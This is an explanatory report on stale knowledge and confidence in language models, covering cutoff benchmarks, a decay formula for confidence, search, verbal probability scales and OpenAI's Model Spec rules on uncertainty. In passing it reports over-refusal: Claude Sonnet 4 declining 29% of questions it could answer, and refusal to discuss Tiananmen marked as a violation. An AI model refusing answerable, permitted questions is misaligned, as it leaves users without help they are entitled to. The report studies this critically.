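*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests for these effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the event dates at which the tested model's scores suddenly fell. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-oss-120B, but the model's scores fell in September 2023, and its answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Its refusals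 rose from 29% to 47% at the first drop, so they may explain part of it.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on about 125,000 tasks from 29 releases of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). The models were about equally accurate on old and new releases when a function had stayed the same, but their accuracy on functions that had changed fell as the releases got newer. This happened even with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training cutoffs came after every release tested. For models whose cutoffs fell between the first and last releases, accuracy on the changed functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to people having written less code for the newer releases by the time the models were trained.

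### Wrong when learned or out of date now

Some of a model's outdated answers were correct when its training ended, while others were already wrong. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) put dated questions to Llama 2, whose cutoff they take to be September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff but had since left office. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it named Toshiba, although Sharp had taken over well before the cutoff.

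A tester can find out why a model is overconfident by marking each answer twice, once against the facts at the model's training cutoff and once against the facts today. If the model is overconfident when marked against the facts at the cutoff, it learned them badly or misjudges what it learned. If it is overconfident only when marked against today's facts, its confidence doesn't allow for the time that has passed.

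### How confidence should fall with time

A simple model of that allowance multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct today}) = P(\text{correct at cutoff}) \times P(\text{no change since})$$

If a fact has the same chance *c* of changing in every year, the chance that it survives *t* years is (1 − *c*)ᵗ. Suppose a model was 95% sure of a software default at its cutoff, such defaults have a 30% chance of changing each year, and 18 months have passed:

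$$0.95 \times 0.7^{1.5} \approx 0.56$$

| Claim | Yearly chance of change | At cutoff | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-changing software default | 30% | 95% | 79% | 56% | 33% |
| A slow-changing official guideline | 5% | 95% | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| The speed of light | about 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If a calibrated model assigned 95% confidence to each of 100 software claims of the first kind, about 56 of the claims would still be right 18 months later. Its expected calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.39, even though its answers had not changed.

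The calculation depends on how old the model's knowledge is. If its knowledge of a library effectively ends a year before its official cutoff, then 30 months have passed instead of 18, and its confidence should be 39%. The model also needs to know today's date, which it can't learn from training.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of change is often unrealistic. The answer to "Where are the next Winter Olympics?" changes on a schedule, and software developers often hold changes for a major release. The formula also assumes that a change always makes the old answer wrong and never makes a wrong answer right. It further assumes that the facts a model usually gets right change as often as the ones it usually gets wrong.

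Developers can estimate the rate of change from release histories. Suppose a library's release notes cover 200 functions for five years and record 150 changes that would make an old answer wrong. The rate is 150/(200 × 5), or 0.15 changes per function per year, so the chance that a given function has at least one such change in a year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. What counts as a change depends on the question. A new optional setting makes an old list of settings incomplete, but old code still runs. In LibEvoBench, 33% to 71% of functions had changed, appeared or disappeared, depending on the library. Those figures would overstate how many old answers had expired, because adding a function usually leaves them correct.

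Elbadry and colleagues tested a similar formula on facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They estimated each fact's rate of change from how often it had changed before the cutoff, then checked whether the formula gave higher scores to facts that had changed since. Its AUROC was 0.709, but it did no better than chance on the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change on record. A developer could give these facts the average rate for similar facts.

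### Whether models know which version they are describing

Many programmers keep using older releases, so the newest answer isn't always the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require code for a particular release of a Python library. The releases date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models tested had probably seen them in training. Leading models of early 2025 solved only about half of the problems. In one, GPT-4o-mini used a setting called `bw` in a plotting function, though the specified release required `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. When models saw the error messages from a failed test, their success rates typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

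Newer models do better, but telling them the library version hardly helps. In one LibEvoBench task, models filled in a missing function call, first from the surrounding code alone, then with a description of the function, and finally with the release number as well. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the release number did not measurably improve it. When three of the models could reason at length, the release number added less than 3 points on functions that had changed.

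Many of the resulting errors are hard to notice. When models couldn't produce the right function, they often used a familiar one that exists in most releases, so the code could run without doing what the programmer wanted. *RustEvo^2* (2025) reports a similar problem in Rust, another programming language, where models often use older patterns even when a newer function was available before their training cutoff.

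Given these results, the first term in the formula should be the probability that the model knows the fact for the user's release. A model may be 95% likely to know how a function worked in some release but much less likely to know how it worked in the one the user has.

### Whether confidence falls for facts that may have changed

A well-calibrated model would be less sure who coaches a football club today than who coached it in 2015. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They collected 4,757 questions, mostly from real users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each one by whether its answer could change. The better models did well when asked directly which questions had lasting answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.637. But across 11 open models, the uncertainty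 in their token probabilities was only weakly correlated with whether the answer could change (0.17 to 0.35). A model can apparently recognise that the answer to a question may change without becoming much less confident in the answer it gives.

Elbadry and colleagues found an even weaker connection in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested 11 existing methods for detecting uncertain or incorrect answers, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, on 3,511 questions. The methods had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56 for identifying facts that had changed since the cutoff, which is close to chance.

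A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. No model could have learned about changes after its training, so the classifier was presumably detecting signs that a fact was likely to change. It worked best on facts that often appear with dates in a large public text collection. The models' activations therefore contained information about how likely a fact was to change that their confidence didn't reflect.

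Neither experiment asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) studies stated confidence but excludes claims whose truth changes over time. It is therefore still unclear how much frontier models lower their stated confidence when a fact may be out of date.

Models sometimes decline to answer questions about recent facts. *TiEBe* (2025), which asks about notable world events, found that accuracy fell for events from 2023 to 2025 and that most models refused more often. Recent claims aren't always harder, though. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of fact-checking claims made after its cutoff and 73% of earlier ones. A model can often recognize a false claim by its implausibility, but it can't work out a new minister's name that way.

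### Perishable facts outside technology

Older test questions show how widely answers expire. Pletenev and colleagues give these examples from popular question sets:

| Question | Answer in the test | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How many teams are in the Greek Super League? | 18 | 14 |
| What is the largest economy in Africa? | Nigeria | South Africa |
| Who is fifth in line to the throne? | Princess Beatrice | Prince Harry |

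A tester who still used the original key would mark the up-to-date answers wrong.

Outdated answers can harm people. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and included no warning that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's probable training cutoff.

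Even claims about pure mathematics can become outdated. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, and for 167 years it was correct to call it unproved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for its current Claude models, so without search or other outside information they would still call the problem open.

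If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that nobody had proved it would become false, although the hypothesis itself would be as true as it was in 1859. The claim that it has been proved should then stay true, so a model that learns it could stay confident for years.

The example also shows the danger of estimating rates from the past. A problem that has gone unsolved for 167 years seems to have about a 0.6% chance of being solved in the next year. By that estimate, a model with a June 2026 cutoff should still have been more than 99% confident in late November that the hypothesis was unproved. But AI had changed how quickly mathematicians were solving problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A developer who used the rate at which problems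 had recently been solved would have expected more change than one who used only this problem's history.

### What search adds

A model that can search can replace an old answer instead of only lowering its confidence in it. Suppose a search finds a current page 90% of the time, the model reads that page correctly 95% of the time, and its answer is wrong in all other cases. Its answers from search are then right about 86% of the time. For the software default with a 30% yearly chance of change, the model's memory becomes less reliable than search about three and a half months after the cutoff. For the speed of light, memory stays at 95%, so relying on this search would make the model less accurate.

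Models can't rely on doubt alone to decide when to search, because a model that is confident in an outdated answer has no apparent reason to look it up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 coding tasks that each named a release, and it never used the tool. A model would do better to consider what kind of claim it is making and how often such claims change.

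Elbadry and colleagues simulated this choice, allowing lookups for a fifth of the questions. Choosing questions by their past rate of change caught 49% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% when they used the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. The classifier that read the model's internal activations caught 63%, but it requires access to those activations.

A model may find the right information and still not use it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries, made after most of the models' training cutoffs. About a quarter of the programs the models wrote ignored the change. Of those that made some use of it, only 43% ran, rising to 66% when the models also got the full documentation. Asking models to reason or review their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 points. Most of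 the models were small or several years old, so frontier models may follow new documentation more reliably.

For software, running the code is often a better check than reading about it. Misra and colleagues gave AI agents several search tools, and with every tool, success rates rose substantially when the agents could also test their programs. An agent with access to the user's computer can also check which release is installed, which it can't learn from a web page.

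### Stale pages and conflicting sources

Web pages go out of date too. One stored copy of Anthropic's model overview recommends starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations behind the current models. A model that found this copy could describe Sonnet 4.5 as the latest and cite Anthropic as its source.

Official pages can also give different dates for the same model. A 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview* says Claude Sonnet 4.6 has reliable knowledge to August 2025 and training data to January 2026. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model was trained on data up to August 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same help page gives July 2025, which is the training data date in the overview. Someone who compared the two models on the help page would be comparing a reliable knowledge date with a training data date.

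After the Riemann announcement, a search could have returned pages that described the hypothesis as open, pages that described an unchecked proof, and pages that reported the certification. Torres's summary from 23 November still has "claimed proof" in its title, although the text reports that the Lean community had certified the proof. The summary also mentions a 940-page draft proof by another mathematician, in which readers had quickly reported problems. A model that confused the two proofs could wrongly conclude that Alpöge's had failed.

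To resolve this conflict, a model should look at when each page was written and whether its author had checked the proof or was repeating someone else. Counting pages wouldn't work, because most pages about the hypothesis were older than the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), for instance, records a full check on 21 November that included a check with a second, independently written program and found no errors. If good sources still disagree, the model can report both answers with their dates.

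### Giving a date, naming the version or declining

When a model can't search, it can include the date of its information in its answer. The claim "pandas gives text columns the type `object`" became outdated in January 2026, but "in 2025, pandas gave text columns the type `object` by default" is still true. The model can state the dated claim just as confidently, and the user knows what to check. However, models may misidentify their own training cutoff. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, xAI's Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. Developers can avoid this by putting the cutoff and today's date in the model's instructions.

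Developers can put important news in a model's instructions. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes one Claude model's instructions, which include a notice about Anthropic's suspension of two other models in June 2026. According to the notice, these events came after the model's cutoff, and the model has no other source of information about them.

Naming the version is more useful than giving a date, because a programmer may still be running an old release. "In pandas 2.3, the default is `object`" stays true after the next release comes out. But the LibEvoBench results suggest that a model can attach a precise version number to a mixture of details from several releases, so its answer should make any uncertainty about the version clear. A model that recommends a version also has to choose a suitable one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because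 code can be correct for a release that is insecure or won't install.

Declining makes sense when an outdated answer could do harm and the model can't check it. A model with 56% confidence in a software default would answer if its threshold for answering were 50% and decline if it were 90%. Models can also decline too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after December 2024, but it also refused 29% of those from the period where its knowledge was strongest.

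Including a date would have helped with the Riemann hypothesis, because "As of June 2026, nobody had proved it" is still true. A confidence threshold wouldn't have helped, because a model could reasonably have been over 99% confident that the hypothesis was still open.

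## Choosing words or numbers for confidence

A model that is 70% confident in an answer can write "70%", write "probably", or explain what it is unsure about. A word such as "probably" works only if the model uses it for roughly the same probability that the user takes it to mean, whatever the subject. Intelligence analysts struggled with this problem long before language models existed.

### Sherman Kent's scale

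In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the planning staff had read it as much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

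Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a scale to prevent this:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events whose chances analysts couldn't estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". Kent also noticed that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" would literally mean 56%, although writers who add "we believe" rarely intend to change the odds. A model that writes "I think it's probably" creates the same confusion about whether "I think" lowers the odds.

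The scale never became compulsory. Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Photo-interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Each convention could work within its own office, but an official who read both kinds of report could easily misread one. Someone who asks a model about physics, history and software could make the same mistake if the model's confidence words meant different things in each field.

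Some words are better suited to a common definition than others. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The analysts most often put "probably" at 75%, and 90% of them answered within 10 percentage points of that figure. They most often put "possibly" at 50%, but only 53% answered within 10 points of it.

Modern official scales roughly agree on what "likely" means. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means a probability of 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% for the IPCC. A claim with a 70% chance of being true is "likely" on all three. The scales agree partly because EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adapts the IPCC's scale. Still, food safety specialists were able to adapt a scale from climate science,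 which suggests that "likely" doesn't need a different meaning in each field.

### How readers understand the words

An official definition helps only if readers apply it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought was intended.

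The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%. Only 3.1% of volunteers who didn't see the definitions gave the phrase a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6.0% of those who could open the table of definitions by clicking a button. For "likely", the figures were 7.7% and 16.4%. This is a strict test, because someone who read "very likely" as 85–95% counted as only partly consistent. But the volunteers' best estimates were also too close to 50%.

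Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and got the same result (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group always saw the numerical range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40% (FERN, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*) and made readings more alike across languages.

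Another remedy is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. Budescu reports that ranges based on Americans' everyday usage matched about 40% of Australian and British interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. He recommends combining the two remedies.

Not everyone at the IPCC saw a need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quote an author of one of the IPCC's summaries, who said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of serious objection is weak evidence that they understood the terms correctly. Kent's colleagues had also agreed on "serious possibility" without objecting, because none of them realised that the others meant something different by it.

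Context also affects how people interpret these words. *Verbal probabilities* notes that interpretations vary with how severe or memorable an event's consequences are, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* adds that they vary with how common people think the event is. A model could therefore use "likely" for 70% in every field and still convey a different probability about a rare disease than about a software update. Putting "70%" beside the word leaves less room for different interpretations.

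### Hedging customs in different disciplines

Academic disciplines hedge at different rates. The linguist Ken Hyland counted hedges in 240 research articles from eight disciplines for *Stance and Engagement* (2005). He found about 18 per 1,000 words in philosophy and about 10 in physics. Marketing and applied linguistics were close to philosophy, and engineering was close to physics.

Hyland attributes the difference mostly to how writers in each field persuade their readers. Physicists share methods and standards of proof, so they can rely on established procedures to support a claim. Philosophers have to win over readers who may reject their starting point, and they hedge to acknowledge that those readers could disagree. Philosophers also used more boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim) than physicists did, which suggests that their hedging didn't only reflect how unsure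 they were.

Copying these habits would make a model's hedges harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in physics and 100 in philosophy, gets 80 right in each, and identifies its doubtful answers equally well in both. Following each field's custom, it writes "probably" in its 20 least certain physics answers and its 40 least certain philosophy answers.

| | Physics | Philosophy |
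|---|---|---|
| Answers with "probably" | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, correct | 8 (40%) | 24 (60%) |
| Answers without "probably" | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, correct | 72 (90%) | 56 (93%) |

If a model copies each discipline's style, "probably" could mean 40% in one field and 60% in another, even though the model is equally accurate in both overall. Copying the style makes sense when a user wants a draft for a philosophy journal, whose readers might find unhedged prose arrogant. But someone who asks the model a question needs to know how reliable the answer is.

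Experiments across languages show that models pick up customs of this kind. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked them to express certainty or uncertainty in each answer. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%), but 59% of its confidence phrases in Japanese were weak, like "I think", while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. These differences match what linguists have found about speakers of the two languages. Some of the effect may come from the sample phrases in the prompts, which crowdworkers wrote in each language, though every prompt contained as many confident phrases as doubtful ones.

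### Whether models' phrases track their accuracy

A model's confidence phrases could still be useful if each one reliably matched a certain accuracy, whatever people take it to mean. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions, on subjects including medicine, law and school mathematics. It defined the meaning of a phrase as the percentage of answers containing it that the model got right. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of general questions and got 20 right, so the phrase meant 65% for that set.

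They then checked whether the phrases kept these meanings, first on new questions from the same set and then on the other sets. For comparison, they asked the models for percentages. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points.

| | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases, same set of questions | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Phrases, other sets | 17.7 | 11.8 |
| Stated percentages | 16.6 | 7.6 |

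The phrases kept their meaning fairly well within a set but not between sets. A phrase such as "fairly certain" tended to go with lower accuracy on tests where the model did worse overall. A model's rankings of its phrases also differed between sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that signalled more confidence than another in medicine might signal less in law. A user would need to learn what the phrases mean for each model and subject separately.

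For GPT-4o, percentages were better calibrated than phrases even within a set. But Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that hedges were better calibrated than percentages in 23 versions of smaller open models. They scored each hedge by the probability that native speakers thought it conveyed. The hedges were still poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.49 in tests with open-ended answers.

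Training can make a model's stated percentages more accurate. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues trained two small models to do this and cut their average calibration error from 25.4% to 6.4% over six sets of questions, four of which the models hadn't trained on. A model's poor percentages before such training are therefore not a good reason to prefer words.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing whether models use the same word for the same probability in every field. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts about floods, cancer, drug allergies, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, which the model summed up with one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices hardly changed with the subject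 and differed from expert definitions by only 8 percentage points on average. The other models' choices were more likely to change with the subject, though not in any consistent direction.

The models were much worse at describing how precise a forecast was. None scored above 0.40 out of 1, and they mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". This may be partly because the test lowered the score of any model that left some of the seven labels unused. Yet even the least precise forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which hardly justifies "completely uncertain". The experiment supplied the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 can describe its own confidence equally well.

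### How far people rely on strong wording

Overconfident wording does the most harm when people act on it. Across the five languages that Rathi and colleagues tested, 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-certainty, as in "I am 100% sure", were wrong. GPT-4o got about 22% of all questions wrong, so its near-certain answers were more reliable than its answers overall, but much less reliable than their wording implied. For the smaller of two Llama models, 49% of near-certain answers were wrong.

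To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues showed hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, to bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. The participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. On average, they relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. People tend to rely even more on plain answers that don't express confidence, so a model that leaves out its confidence can mislead them just as badly.

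The risk depends on both the model's wording and the reader's response to it:

$$P(\text{wrong and relied on} \mid \text{strong wording}) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strong wording}) \times P(\text{relied on} \mid \text{strong wording})$$

For GPT-4o, this comes to 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes people would rely on answers to exam questions as much as they relied on answers to geography trivia.

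GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less warning. Something similar could happen across disciplines if, for example, philosophers learned to ignore a model's constant "perhaps".

How people interpret a phrase doesn't fully predict how they will act on it. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers assigned lower probabilities to confident phrases than readers of the other six languages did, whereas Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on such phrases more. The two experiments used different phrases, so the results may not conflict. But to find out whether a hedge works, developers should watch what users do after reading it, as well as ask them what it means.

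### Matching the wording to measured confidence

A developer can also measure a model's confidence first and then choose the words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a program that does this in four steps:

1. It estimates confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 repeated answers.
2. It corrects the estimate with a curve fitted to marked answers.
3. It looks up hedges that convey about the same confidence.
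4. A language model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

The program cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the test, when it started from agreement among answers. It cut the error by 30% to 62% when the correction curve came from a different test. Just telling the models to hedge worked much less well. A model's own phrases change meaning between subjects, but a program that chooses phrases to match a measured probability can keep their meaning steadier.

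The correction carries over only if the model errs in the same direction on both tests. The experiment also used three small language models in place of human readers. Given how people misread the IPCC's terms, a hedge that conveys 70% to a language model may convey something else to a person.

### Numbers, words and reasons

A number such as "70%" gives the level of confidence most exactly and means the same in every field. Many people still prefer words because numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Neither a number nor a word such as "probably" shows what the doubt is about.

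Kent describes an intelligence briefing in which an officer reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, because all the aircraft on it are military. The officer adds that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways, though its leaders may not have decided yet. Better intelligence could settle today whether the airfield is military, but perhaps nothing could settle today whether the runways will be lengthened. Kent also complains that when analysts wrote that something "suggests" a conclusion, they almost never explained why.

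The model is 70% confident in each answer below, so "probably" is the right word for each on Kent's scale. Only the longer versions show the user why the model is unsure.

| Kind of claim | With a hedge only | With a number and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | The half-life of iodine-125 is probably about 59 days. | The half-life of iodine-125 is about 59 days. Physicists have measured it precisely, but I'm only about 70% sure I remember the figure, so check it in a table of isotopes. |
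| Disputed interpretation | Most historians of July 1914 probably think Germany did more than Russia to cause a general war. | Most historians of July 1914 think Germany did more than Russia to cause a general war. I'm about 70% sure of that, because I know of no survey and some, such as Christopher Clark, spread the responsibility more widely. |
| Perishable detail | Text columns in pandas probably have the type `object`. | Text columns in pandas 2.3 have the type `object`. I'm only about 70% sure that your version does the same, because a later release may have changed the default. Running `df.dtypes` will show you. |

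In the historical answer, the 70% applies to what most historians think, not to whether they are right. In the pandas answer, a user who saw only "probably" would know that the type might be wrong but not how to find out. If the answer also gives the reason for the doubt, the user can check the type with one line of code.

One objection is that reasons make answers too long. The longer versions in the table have two to four times as many words as the short ones, and a page of them would be tiring to read. Users might also skip the reasons, which would make the extra words useless.

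User studies suggest that people respond to added text, though not always helpfully. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, although people relied less on incorrect ones when the model gave sources. The explanations in these studies mostly supported the answer. A reason for doubt might have the opposite effect, but a careful account of an isotope's half-life could also make someone trust the answer more.

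Another experiment suggests that it matters whether a model attributes doubt to itself or to the subject, a distinction similar to the one between the isotope and historical answers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and another group of colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

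None of these experiments compared a percentage, a hedge, and a hedge with a reason for doubt on the same answers. A developer could run that comparison and record how often users check the incorrect answers and whether they use a suitable method, such as looking in a table for the isotope answer or running the code for the pandas answer.

Until someone does this, a sensible compromise is for models to give reasons only for claims that are both doubtful and important to the user. Kent warned that readers who see too many trivial uses of "possible" may overlook the one that matters. The reason should also appear right next to the claim. The IPCC's readers benefited more from numbers printed beside each term than from a table they had to open. A general warning at the end of every answer that the model can make mistakes is even easier to ignore than such a table.

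## Writing the rule into a model's honesty specification

Once a developer has decided how a model should express confidence, it still has to write the decision down in a form that trainers and testers can use. Companies do this in an honesty specification, the part of their published description of intended model behaviour that covers truthfulness and uncertainty. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The first version appeared in May 2024, and the eighth, of 29 October 2026, reorganised the whole document, so it matters which version a quotation comes from.

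### Causes of doubt in the 2025 Model Spec

The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 had no separate confidence rules for science, history and software. Instead, it listed causes of uncertainty, each of which occurs in more than one field.

| Cause of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning | The half-life of a rare isotope, which the model may misremember |
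| Outdated information | The default type of a text column in pandas |
| An unclear request | A pandas question from someone who hasn't named a release |
| "Inherent world limitations" | Whether a general war would have begun in 1914 if Russia had not mobilised |
| Events still to come | Whether the next major release will change the default again |

OpenAI gave historical counterfactuals as an example of the fourth cause, where there is no definitive answer. That is true of many counterfactuals but not all. For example, France and Germany would have been at war in August 1914 even if Britain had stayed out, because Germany declared war on France on 3 August, a day before Britain joined. A model that hedged on every counterfactual would be underconfident about this one.

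The default in the 2025 text was to use conversational hedges such as "I think" rather than percentages. These read naturally, but the same hedge from a model tends to correspond to different accuracy in different subjects. The text also included an instruction to present opinions as subjective rather than uncertain. This is sensible for "the Treaty of Versailles was unjust", because a user won't mistake the answer for a forecast. It works less well for "German policy did more than Russian policy to cause the war". That claim involves judgement, but there is documentary evidence for and against it, and a student who hears only that it is subjective may conclude that any answer is as good as another.

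The rule on expressing uncertainty also had little authority. It was a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels, so a user can override it without meaning to, arguably just by asking for a one-word answer about pandas. The rule against lying was one level higher, so only an explicit instruction could override it, and it covered withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If the model is 56% sure that the default is `object`, answering "`object`" with no hedge obeys the request for one word but comes close to a lie of omission. A developer who cares about claims that go out of date could avoid this conflict by putting both rules at the same level.

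### Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence

In the 2025 text, the default for questions without an agreed answer depended on the kind of question. On factual questions, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to give laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but to call slavery and genocide wrong. Where there were several significant views, it was to give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

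Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but the rule doesn't specify which to follow when they conflict. In the 1920s, for example, many German historians denied the blank cheque despite the telegrams. A model that went by acceptance among German historians at the time would have given the denial a good deal of space, while one that went by the evidence would have mentioned it in a sentence. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, though opinion may be split quite differently among specialists on July 1914, historians in general and the public.

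The amount of space a model gives a view is a poor signal of confidence. If 15% of specialists hold a view and the model gives it 15% of the words, the user won't work out the level of support from the length, so the model has to state that few specialists hold it.

OpenAI was clearer about evasion. It treated refusing to discuss a polarising event as an agenda in itself. In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer begins with the protests and massacre of 1989 and mentions the censorship that followed. OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation. It did the same for a paragraph on the square's cultural importance, even though every sentence in it could be true.

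### What survived the revision of October 2026

The new version groups OpenAI's rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the August version, reports that the heading "Seek the truth together", which had introduced the rules on objectivity, has been removed. Parts of those rules remain in the new version.

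| In the 2025 text | In the version of 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty | Kept, under "honesty and transparency" |
| An objective point of view by default | Kept as one of the stronger defaults |
| Five levels of authority | Kept |
| Detailed guidance on style | Mostly removed |
| List of causes, conversational hedges, opinions as subjective, proportionate attention, ranking of answers | Not mentioned in news summaries of the changes |

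Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On objectivity, it reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

The passages in the last row may well have survived in some form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. But the preference for conversational hedges is close to the style guidance that OpenAI cut. Anyone who relies on these passages should date them to 2025.

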